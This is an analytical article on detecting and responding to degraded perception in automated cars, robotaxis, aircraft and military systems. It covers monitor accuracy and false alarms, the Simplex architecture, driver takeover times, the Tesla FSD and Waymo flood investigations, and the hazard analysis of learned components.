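In the strongest fog, the monitor rejected almost every image, although the network was right on about 70% of them. The monitor correctly found that the images were unusual, and it caught nearly all the errors because it accepted hardly any images. With the frosted-glass blur, the network's error rate nearly doubled from its original level, but the monitor rejected no more images than before. The blur mixes up neighbouring pixels, which probably leaves overall brightness and colour mostly unchanged.

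Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because such damage is rare in practice. That is reasonable for heavy noise, which suggests a faulty camera, but less convincing for fog, which can last for a whole journey.

Monitoring the network's internal values had the opposite weakness. At the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught only 6% of these errors. It also rejected almost half of the images the network got right. A likely reason for the missed errors is that the monitor examines only the boxes the network reports. When noise hides the runway completely, the network reports no box, so the monitor has nothing to reject. The researchers recommend using the two monitors in sequence, the first to remove clearly abnormal images and the second to look for errors in the rest.

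### A monitor with readable rules

Engineers often cannot tell why a monitor rejected an image, particularly if the monitor is itself a neural network. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, designed a monitor whose rules people can read. It groups past images by conditions such as weather, street type, time of day, brightness and contrast. Each group has a typical example, called a prototype, and a rule that predicts whether the detector will make an error in those conditions.

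The groups are "fuzzy", which means that an image can belong to one to a greater or lesser degree. If *d* is the distance between an image's conditions and the prototype, and σ describes how spread out the group is, then:

membership = 1 / (1 + *d*²/σ²)

An image that matches the prototype exactly has a membership of 1. Membership falls to 0.5 at a distance of σ and to 0.1 at 3σ.

Salvi and colleagues used images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes, and a large version of the YOLOv5 detector. Their method sorted 6,127 images into ten groups, and membership in two of these groups predicted unreliable detection. One contained dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights, and the other contained images of city streets on overcast days with certain values of brightness and contrast. The researchers excluded both groups from the operational design domain. They then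 tested the monitor on the 87% of a separate set of 2,626 images that fell inside the remaining domain.

The paper's abstract presents the monitor as safer than the alternatives without a loss of availability, but the results do not support the claim about safety. The detector missed an object in about 41% of the images, and the monitor flagged about 4% of these. Its safety gain was 1.75% and its availability cost 1.4%, both the lowest of the five monitors compared. A monitor that raised alarms at random had a safety gain of 20% and an availability cost of 24%. The paper's monitor raised few false alarms, but this is not much of an achievement because it rarely raised any alarm.

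In a second test, the researchers counted only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. These occurred in about 0.5% of the images, or roughly a dozen. The fuzzy monitor detected none of them and wrongly rejected 3.2% of the images. A neural-network monitor detected about 85% of the dangerous misses but wrongly rejected 77% of all images, so it was hardly better than chance.

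Salvi and colleagues attribute the low safety gain to the restricted design domain, which had already removed the worst conditions. This explanation fits the second test, where few dangerous misses remained, but not the first, where two images in five still contained an error. The first set of results also seems inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but the sums range from 40% to 47%, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

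The readable rules may be more useful during design. An engineer can look at the prototype for clear nights, recognise a type of scene that the detector handles badly, and collect more training images of it. Conditions such as weather and street type seem too coarse to predict an error on a particular image, because most misses depend on details such as an object's size or what partly hides it.

### Why most alarms can be false

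A monitor could perform far better than those in either study and still be wrong in most of its alarms, simply because serious degradation is rare. Suppose a car divides its driving time into windows of ten seconds, and perception is degraded in 1 window out of 1,000. A monitor detects 95% of the degraded windows and raises a false alarm in 1% of the normal ones. In 100,000 windows, 100 are degraded and 99,900 are normal. The monitor raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is correct is:

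P(degraded | alarm) = 95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

The car would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes, while real degradation would occur about once every three hours. A driver who gets ten false warnings for every correct one will soon ignore them.

Test results can hide this problem. If engineers test the same monitor on equal numbers of degraded and normal windows, 99% of its alarms are correct. That percentage is higher than on the road only because degraded windows are more common in the test. To predict how the monitor will perform in use, engineers need to know how often degradation occurs on the road as well as the monitor's two error rates.

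A stricter threshold helps only partly. If it lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 60%, about 38% of alarms would be correct, but the monitor would miss 40% of degraded windows.

Waiting for a second consecutive alarm reduces false alarms, but how much depends on how often they repeat. If the false alarms in successive windows were independent, only 0.01% of normal windows would produce two in a row. The monitor would still detect about 90% of cases in which the degradation lasted for both windows, and about 90% of its alarms would be correct. But the cause of a false alarm, such as a long avenue of dark trees, is often still present ten seconds later. If half of the false alarms repeat, only about 15% of the confirmed alarms are correct. Waiting also delays the warning by ten seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres.

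More information about current conditions helps a monitor without adding a delay. If a weather service reports fog in the area, degradation might affect 1 window in 5, and 96% of the same monitor's alarms would then be correct. A monitor could therefore use a lower threshold in fog than on a clear day, provided the weather report is right.

The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how the car reacts. Slowing slightly every 17 minutes is a nuisance, but stopping on a motorway that often would be dangerous.

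### Which part of the chain has failed?

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the cause, because a dirty lens needs cleaning and fog calls for a lower speed. Han and colleagues tested a method for telling causes apart on a simulated spacecraft that navigates around an asteroid with a single camera. They simulated three faults: a rotation of the spacecraft that made the image turn quickly, a broken lens that made part of the image show random pixels, and extreme lighting that hid much of the asteroid's surface.

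The software computes six measures from the images and the spacecraft's motion, including the number of recognisable surface points, the number of those points that do not move between images, and image sharpness. Each fault changes these measures differently. Rotation and bad lighting both reduce the number of recognisable points, but only rotation also raises the measures of motion. A broken lens increases the number of points that do not move.

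The software starts with a probability for each fault and updates it with every new set of measurements *r*:

new probability of fault *i* ∝ old probability of fault *i* × P(*r* | fault *i*)

Suppose all three faults are equally likely at first. Many stationary points then appear, which has a 60% probability if the lens is broken and a 10% probability under either of the other faults. The probability of a broken lens rises from 33% to 75%, and to about 95% if a second, independent measurement gives the same result. These numbers are invented, but Han and colleagues use the same rule.

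The software can also turn the spacecraft to make the faults easier to distinguish. When the camera turns, the asteroid's surface moves across the image, while damage to the lens stays in place. The software chooses each movement by balancing how clearly it should separate the possible faults against how far it strays from the planned path. For severe faults, every method tested identified the cause within 0.4 seconds. For mild faults, only the method with deliberate movements succeeded in all three cases. A car cannot swerve to test its camera, but ordinary bends in the road might provide some of the same information.

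The method assumes that only one fault occurs at a time, which excludes cases such as a dirty lens in fog. It also needs a list of possible faults and examples of how each affects the measurements, so an unlisted fault may be mistaken for a listed one. The simulated perception chain used geometry to calculate its position from known surface points and contained no neural network. The experiment therefore shows that software can distinguish some causes of a bad image, but it provides no evidence that the method can recognise a learned component's error when the image is good.

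### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

The most detailed public information about a monitor in ordinary cars comes from a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that drives the car while the driver supervises it. When Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to detect when the cameras are degraded and warn the driver. The investigation began in October 2024, when NHTSA opened PE24031, a preliminary evaluation of the system in poor visibility.

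NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed this first stage on 18 March 2026, reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD did not detect the problem or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these further crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

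The fatal crash happened in November 2023, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the car struck a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, this update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. The update could have affected a crash without preventing it, so three is closer to an upper estimate of how many it would have prevented. Tesla also made this assessment already knowing the conditions of each crash.

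The nine crashes do not show how often the monitor fails, because NHTSA selected only cases in which a crash had occurred in poor visibility and so left out journeys on which the system warned the driver in time. Some relevant crashes may also be missing. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

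The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on the day it closed the preliminary evaluation. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. EcoloAuto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla*, which relays a Reuters report, adds that the agency planned to examine six more possibly related incidents.

The agency followed this with detailed questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July. For each condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver, Tesla has to state how much time passes:

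- from the moment something first obscures the view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to remain active
- from detection until the driver receives an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

These intervals matter because a monitor can be accurate and still too slow. If a monitor needs two seconds of images to recognise glare and the alert follows one second later, a car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres before the driver is warned. For each crash, the agency also wants to know how long before impact the last visibility alert came.

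Other NHTSA questions concern the balance between missed degradation and false alarms. The agency asks for counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correctly ignored cases, and the thresholds for two versions of the monitoring software. It also asks about every update since April 2023 meant to reduce unnecessary braking or slowing in poor visibility, including whether the change made the system miss more real cases. With these counts, the agency could calculate the measures researchers use for experimental monitors. To predict what share of alarms would be correct on the road, it would also need to know whether poor visibility is as common in Tesla's test data as in actual driving.

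According to the letter, in 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asks for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. A less noticeable alert might annoy drivers less when it is false, but it is also easier to overlook when it is correct.

Tesla has said publicly that a newer technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA asks which cars have it and whether it would have improved detection in each crash. If the claim is right, it would reduce the need for a monitor in glare, but a monitor would still be needed in fog and dust, which block light before it reaches the camera.

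Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In early December the case was apparently still open, and no recall or published reply was known. An engineering analysis often precedes a recall, but an open investigation does not mean the agency has found a defect, and its letter still refers to an "alleged defect".

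## What should the vehicle do when perception degrades?

A monitor's alarm prevents a crash only if the vehicle then does something safer than carrying on. Engineers call the reduced operation that follows an alarm a degraded mode, and they mostly choose among five responses.

| Response | Example | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Drive at 69 km/h instead of 108 in fog | Traffic behind may not slow down, and some hazards are just as bad at low speed |
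| Restrict the operating area | Keep cars off low-lying roads in heavy rain | Does not help a car that is already there |
| Switch to a simpler channel | Brake for any solid object that the lidar finds ahead | The simple channel may detect too little or brake too often |
| Stop | Pull over and wait | The place may be dangerous, or the vehicle may be in the air |
| Hand over to a person | Sound a chime and ask the driver to steer | The person may need more time than is left |

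A vehicle can combine these, for example by slowing down while it asks the driver to take over. The time available depends on what has failed. A car that loses one of several cameras may be able to continue to the next exit. A car that loses all its forward sensors at 30 m/s has to brake at once, and even if it decelerates at 6 m/s², it travels another 75 metres without any new information about the road.

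### How slow is slow enough?

As with the night-time emergency brake, the car has to be able to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects obstacles. For any response time *t* and braking rate *a*, the stopping distance from a speed *v* is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Suppose the response takes 1.5 seconds and the car brakes at 6 m/s². At 30 m/s (108 km/h), it travels 45 metres before it starts to brake and 75 metres while braking, or 120 metres in total. If fog cuts reliable detection to 60 metres, the highest safe speed follows from setting *d* to 60:

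*v*² + 18*v* − 720 = 0, so *v* ≈ 19.3 m/s (69 km/h)

When its detection range halves, the car can keep more than half its speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. But if it stayed at 30 m/s (108 km/h), it would have 15 metres left for braking and would hit the obstacle at 97 km/h.

The safe speed depends heavily on the assumptions. If the road is also wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it drops to 60 km/h. An error in the detection range matters just as much. If the software assumes 60 metres and the true range is 45 metres, a car travelling at the calculated 69 km/h hits the obstacle at 48 km/h.

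Slowing down also takes distance. If the car brakes gently at 2 m/s², it needs 132 metres to slow from 30 to 19.3 m/s, and until then it is too fast for what it can detect. Harder braking shortens this distance but makes a collision from behind more likely, since the drivers behind are in the same fog. It is therefore better to slow down before reaching the fog, based on a weather report or warnings from other cars.

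### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops on a foggy motorway becomes an obstacle that drivers behind will notice late. Level crossings and tunnels are also bad places to stop. To reach a better place, the car has to find the hard shoulder and check that it is empty, which requires perception. Designers therefore need to make sure that the problem that triggers a stop does not also disable the sensors and software the car needs to stop safely.

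A vehicle's attempt to stop safely can go wrong. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), a passenger said her driverless taxi tried to pull over during a flood but chose a flooded church car park and got stuck. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.

Stopping also works less well for a fleet than for a single car, because a power cut or a storm can make many cars stop at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left several Waymo cars blocking the streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

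An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, because its wings need forward speed to keep it in the air. If the camera network loses the runway during an approach, the crew or autopilot can climb away and try again, but the aircraft then needs enough fuel and another way to find the runway. A multirotor drone can hover until its battery runs low. Landing immediately may also require the perception that has degraded. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) considers an air taxi that flies among homes and workplaces and needs reliable obstacle detection for every manoeuvre, including landing.

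Engineers call a system fail-safe if it enters a safe state after a fault, and fail-operational if it keeps working. A car's backup channel may only need to get the car to the roadside, whereas an aircraft's must be able to complete the flight.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture for systems whose best controller is too complex to verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts in systems that contain neural networks. A high-performance controller normally runs the vehicle but is not guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller performs less well, but engineers can verify its behavior. A monitor selects which one controls the vehicle.

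The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent a crash. Suppose the safe controller can only brake, at 6 m/s², and the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a parked lorry. The car needs about 33 metres to stop, even without any delay. If the monitor switches at 30 metres, the car hits the lorry even though the safe controller works perfectly. If it switches at 100 metres, the car brakes before the high-performance controller can steer around the lorry. Engineers therefore have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

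One such rule, used in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), compares reachable sets. Software calculates the vehicle's reachable set, which is every position it could reach within a short time, and does the same for other vehicles. If the vehicle's set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's set, the safe controller takes over. The calculation includes only obstacles that perception has reported, so this rule does not protect a pedestrian whom the network misses.

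Perception Simplex addresses this gap by adding a second, simpler obstacle detector. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe how it works. The detector contains no learned component. It groups lidar points by their geometry and reports that something is there, but not what it is. Under stated conditions, engineers can prove that it detects every obstacle at distance *x* whose height *y* satisfies:

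*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm. With invented values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.2 metres, the detector is certain to find a child 1.1 metres tall at up to 90 metres and a half-metre box at up to 30 metres. With the response time and braking from the fog example, the car could travel at 90 km/h and still stop for the child, but at only 43 km/h if it also had to stop for the box. The smallest obstacle the guarantee has to cover therefore sets the speed limit. If the network misses an obstacle that the simple detector reports as critical, the safety layer brakes the car to a full stop.

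### Letting the safety layer use learned output

Perception Simplex does not detect lanes, so it may brake for a car parked safely beside the road. The learned part of the system does detect lanes, but according to Bansal and colleagues, certification standards keep such unverifiable information out of the safety layer. Their Synergistic Simplex allows some of it in and lets the two layers exchange information.

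In one approach, the safety layer sends the position of a missed obstacle to the planner instead of braking immediately. The planner proposes a new path, and the safety layer checks it. If the path is not safe, the car brakes.

The learned part, in turn, sends the lane boundaries to the safety layer, which brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores those further away.

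The researchers derive a condition that determines which learned outputs the safety layer may use. They draw the software as a diagram with an arrow from one function to another wherever a fault in the first could corrupt the second. The safety layer may use an output if no path of arrows connects it to the learned obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection meets this condition in their system. The software that prepares sensor data for the detector does not, because a fault there could make the detector miss an obstacle and also give the safety layer wrong data. The condition also excludes outputs that depend on the detector, such as the planned path, because using them would create a loop that the researchers' proof does not cover.

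With this condition, the car remains protected if the network misses an obstacle and the lanes are correct. The guarantee does not apply if both are wrong. Let *f*₁ be the probability that wrong lanes lead to a dangerous plan, *f*₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the probability that wrong lanes mislead the safety layer. When both faults are present, the probability of a dangerous plan is:

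| System | Formula | With *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.9, *f*₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 0.92 |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 0.56 |

With these invented values, using the lane information halves the protection. Bansal and colleagues reply, correctly, that neither version guarantees anything in this case and that a car with wrong lane boundaries is in danger anyway. But the case may not be rare. Lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor data, so low sun could spoil both at once even though no arrow connects them.

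The proof also assumes that the sensors work properly and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car. The first assumption rules out lost or corrupted sensor data, so the safety layer guards against a network that misinterprets a good signal, but its guarantee would not apply to a lidar weakened by fog.

### What did the experiments show?

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in the CARLA driving simulator, in clear daylight and without traffic. They imitated missed obstacles by recording the network's driving commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. They ran each system ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in a neighbouring lane.

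| System | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both safety layers prevented every collision. Neither completed a route with the obstacle in the lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. With the obstacle in the next lane, there were no collisions, and the lane information raised the number of completed routes from one to seven. These seven took about 15 seconds on average, compared with 10.5 seconds for the network alone. The gain is probably real despite the small number of runs, but it comes from a single type of scene in which the researchers assumed correct lane detection.

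Bansal and colleagues tested the other link in a different simulator, nuPlan, because the network in CARLA cannot accept instructions from a safety layer. The car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane, succeeding when the planner changed lanes early enough. They report no result for the same planner without the link, so it is unclear how many of the 29 routes the car would have completed anyway. They have not yet tested both links in one vehicle.

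### Too cautious and too limited

Perception Simplex stopped for a harmless obstacle in nine of ten runs, which would make a car unusable on a street with parked vehicles. Excessive caution can also make a car less safe, because developers may switch off a safety function that intervenes too often or erratically, as Uber did before the Tempe crash.

The simple channel also covers few hazards. Its guarantee applies to stationary objects, not to a pedestrian who steps into the road. Bansal and colleagues argue that the guarantee is still useful on motorways, where traffic ahead moves away from the car and a barrier separates it from oncoming vehicles. The detector detects objects with height, so it would miss a flat hazard such as standing water.

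Engineers could extend the channel to cover moving objects and water, but each addition makes the channel harder to verify. A simple channel is therefore most convincing as protection against a few well-defined accidents, such as driving into a stationary lorry, and the vehicle needs other fallbacks for other accidents.

### Can a person take over in time?

Handing control to the driver is useful only if the driver can understand the situation and react before the vehicle reaches the hazard. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this problem and defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate if the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel.

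A takeover request cannot replace slowing down, because the driver may respond too late. In one analysis in the review, covering 520 takeover cases, the studies' average takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and needs another 75 metres to stop. In the fog example, the car would hit the obstacle 60 metres ahead after two seconds, before a typical driver had touched the brake.

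The average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers need. Suppose nine drivers take over in 2 seconds and the tenth needs 10. The average is 2.8 seconds, so allowing 3 seconds seems sufficient, but the tenth driver needs 7 seconds more. Liang and colleagues report that real takeover times are skewed in this way. Demanding tasks such as solving problems tend to lengthen them, while urgent situations shorten them.

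Giving every driver much more time would not fully solve the problem, because drivers may treat a request to take over as a false alarm if it comes long before any visible danger. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, though they say this approach needs further research. The car would have to judge the driver's state reliably.

Some cars give drivers far less time than any of these figures. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations beyond the limits of their steering assistance. On average, one car warned the driver 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The researchers describe 2.72 seconds as the minimum for a safe takeover, but that figure is an average, so many drivers would need longer.

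Drivers who are watching the road often act without a takeover request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analysed 6,206 takeovers in recordings from 364 people using assistance systems that they had to supervise continuously. It excluded takeovers in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. This is encouraging, but the recordings include only drivers who took over, so they would not include someone who looked at a phone and never reacted.

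The danger often continues to grow after the driver takes over. In 2,031 events, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. This is partly due to how the events were selected, since a gap that is still closing will usually shrink further. But in events with braking, the average time to collision did not reach its lowest point until about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. An emergency brake should therefore stay active during the handover.

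A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its operator relies on remote staff. They can help a car that has already stopped, as in the flooded car park in Atlanta, but they can hardly take over within half a second.

### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but drove on. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo had got stuck in high water in the city on 4 April.

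Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected system because, on faster roads, they might slow but not stop after detecting floodwater. In the San Antonio incident, the car had detected the water, so a better detector alone might not have kept it out of the creek. Slowing down helps with a pothole or a hidden pedestrian, but it does little against deep water. A two-tonne car with a floor area of 8 square metres starts to float when the water rises 25 centimetres above the underside of its floor, however slowly it is moving.

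Another Waymo recall concerned a similar error. On 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*.

Waymo gives no cause for the flooding defect in its filing, but deciding whether to stop is difficult because a car often cannot tell how deep the water is. Suppose driving into impassable water is 1,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. The car should then stop whenever the probability that the water is impassable exceeds 1 in 1,000, so it will also stop at many harmless puddles. In early May, a Waymo in Austin blocked a lane because of water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. An unnecessary stop is more dangerous on a faster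 road, and if it is ten times as bad there, the threshold rises to 1 in 100. A trade-off like this might explain why the defect affected only faster roads, but this is a guess.

As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive through weather-related controls and map changes. This made a car less likely to reach a flooded road, but it did not change what the car would do there. On 20 May, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, while San Antonio had been without service since April, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Weather controls also do not account for flooding from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's question about how its cars would respond to one.

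The passenger in Atlanta said her taxi left the car park and then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If she is right, that car failed differently from the one in San Antonio, because it either did not detect the water or estimated that it was shallow.

KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that Waymo resumed service in the city in September after software updates that included floodwater detection. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. One Waymo blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled on a flooded road, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m., by which time its cars were already obstructing traffic.

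## What changes in military use?

Military vehicles and aircraft use the same kinds of sensors and networks as cars, so the same failure modes apply, but the causes, frequency and harm of those failures change. A robotaxi can usually stop and wait for staff when its perception degrades, but a military system may not be able to. It may also face opponents who try to blind its cameras, which other road users don't normally do. In a webinar summary, CSIAC, a US Department of Defense information centre, defines a military system's reliability as its ability to complete a specific mission without failure. It lists adversarial attacks and problems in human-machine teamwork among the newer ways a mission can fail.

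### An opponent who looks for weaknesses

In military use, an opponent has a strong incentive to create the conditions in which a network fails, whereas fog is no more common when a network handles it badly. An FMEA should therefore list camouflage, decoys and jamming as causes of failure. Camouflage makes the network more likely to miss an object or misclassify it, a decoy produces a false detection, and jamming interrupts satellite navigation or a radio link.

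In military use, it is hard to estimate how often the causes of failure will occur, because an opponent can make them more frequent. Suppose a network misses 2% of vehicles in ordinary conditions and 60% in an unusual condition that arises naturally 5% of the time. Its average miss rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60%, or 4.9%. If an opponent can bring about the unusual condition half the time, the rate rises to 31%, although the network is the same and the original test was correct. For the same reason, a long run of tests without a failure is weak evidence of reliability in military use, unless someone was trying to cause a failure during the tests.

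If every aircraft in a unit runs the same network, an opponent can also choose when a common-cause failure happens. Engineers who cannot estimate how likely such a failure is can still assume it happens and work out what the system would do next.

### Little data, little power and poor links

Carmakers can record millions of ordinary journeys, but military developers cannot photograph an opponent's vehicles from every angle in every season. They may have only a few dozen real images of a new type. If a network classifies all 30 such images in a test correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Developers can add simulated images, but a good result on these does not show that the network will recognise the real vehicle.

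A small aircraft also has little power to spare for computing. Suppose its battery holds 500 watt-hours and flying takes 250 watts, so it can fly for two hours. A computer that draws another 50 watts would shorten the flight to 100 minutes. Developers may therefore choose a smaller network that uses less power but misses more objects.

When a radio link fails, nobody can remotely check what the network reports. Poor links can also corrupt the software. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, describe a hypothetical ship whose crew has to load new training data into a weapon already on board. The download is interrupted several times, and the checksums that should reveal a damaged file are lost. The crew believes the update has worked, and nobody can tell how the weapon will behave. Requiring the weapon to keep its old software until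 the new file passes a check would prevent this failure.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

A supply vehicle that stops when its perception degrades may be stranded where it can be attacked. An air defence system that shuts down leaves the people it protects exposed.

*Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, describes how a Patriot air defence system failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. According to the article, the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The software had no learned component, but developers of learned systems can also be wrong about how people will use them.

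The safe response also depends on the mission. Holding fire is usually the safest response to doubt for a weapon that attacks vehicles, but if a missile defence system holds fire, the people it is supposed to protect may die.

### A thermal camera that recognises vehicles

Suppose a small uncrewed aircraft carries a thermal camera, and a network labels the vehicles below as military or civilian. The camera's 10-degree field of view is 640 pixels wide, so a six-metre lorry three kilometres away spans only about seven pixels. At that size, the image shows little more than a rough outline and a warm engine. In surveillance, the network's labels go to an analyst who maintains a map, while in weapon use they help determine what to attack.

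| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect in surveillance | Effect in weapon use | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | Vehicle as warm as the ground, or camouflage | Gap in the map, perhaps until a later flight | Target escapes, or a civilian vehicle beside it goes unnoticed | Second kind of sensor |
| False detection | Decoy, or a rock warmed by the sun | Analyst wastes time | Attack on an empty place or on people nearby | Confirmation from another source |
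| Wrong class | Too few pixels, or an unfamiliar civilian lorry | Wrong entry that an analyst may correct | Attack on civilians or friendly troops | An "unknown" class and a closer image |
| Late detection | Overheated processor or slow link | Outdated entry | Vehicle has moved, and somebody else may be there | Reports that expire after a set time |
| Wrong position | Jammed satellite navigation | Vehicle in the wrong place on the map | Attack on the wrong place | Comparison with landmarks |

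A missed target does not lead to an attack, so in weapon use it may be the least harmful error in the table. But if the network misses a bus beside the target, people may die in an attack on an area that seemed empty. A test that counts only how many targets the network finds would not measure this danger. Further flights can correct some misses, since a vehicle that was as warm as the ground at sunset may stand out an hour later, but a camouflaged one may still be hidden.

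The harm from a delayed report depends on how people use it. A vehicle at 54 km/h travels 300 metres in 20 seconds. That hardly matters for a map of the day's traffic, but an attack on the reported position could hit whoever has arrived there since.

The two uses differ most when the network assigns the wrong class. Suppose an area contains 5 military vehicles and 500 civilian ones, and the network recognises 90% of the military vehicles but labels 2% of the civilian ones as military. On average, it labels 4.5 military vehicles correctly and 10 civilian vehicles as military, so 69% of its "military" labels are false. An analyst could check these 14 or 15 images in a few minutes. A weapon that acted on every label would attack more than twice as many civilian vehicles as military ones.

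Nagy and Miller overlook this effect in one of their own examples. In it, an algorithm that has to tell a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower is right 90% of the time, and they conclude that it has a 10% likelihood of choosing a hospital or church. The actual likelihood depends on how many such buildings there are for each launcher and on which mistakes make up the 10%. They are right that 90% accuracy, which would be good enough for recommending shoes, is far too low here.

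### Hazard analysis for the US Navy

In a functional hazard analysis, engineers list what a system has to do and assess how much harm would follow if each function failed. The Navy's weapons safety organisation funded *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), which adapts the method to learned components.

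The researchers invented a system in which two robots walk to a recipient and hand over hazardous packages at the same moment. Satellite navigation guides the robots most of the way, then a network trained largely on simulated images tries to recognize the recipient. Delivery to anyone else counts as a catastrophe. The researchers call the recognition function a "seeker", the term for the part of a missile that finds its target, so the robots seem to be an unclassified stand-in for weapons.

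The existing method identified the dangerous functions without difficulty, because a wrong delivery is equally severe whether a neural network or ordinary code causes it. The later checks were harder because US military safety rules require detailed code analysis when software can cause a catastrophe without anyone intervening, and such analysis reveals little about a neural network. The researchers therefore use reduced autonomy as their main safety control. If a person or a conventional device can check the network, its function falls into a less demanding category.

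Their six recommendations can be condensed into a few questions for developers:

- Did they build the function from simulated data, or from a sample of the cases it will meet? If so, it needs special scrutiny.
- Could ordinary code do the job?
- Why can't a person or a conventional system check the result?
- Could incoming data be corrupted, and did the training data include such corruption?
- Where did the training data come from, and do they match the conditions of use?

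Almost every network meets the first criterion, so the question can be used to identify learned components but not to rank them by risk. The second question may be the most valuable, because a function that does not need a network can be built without a network's problems.

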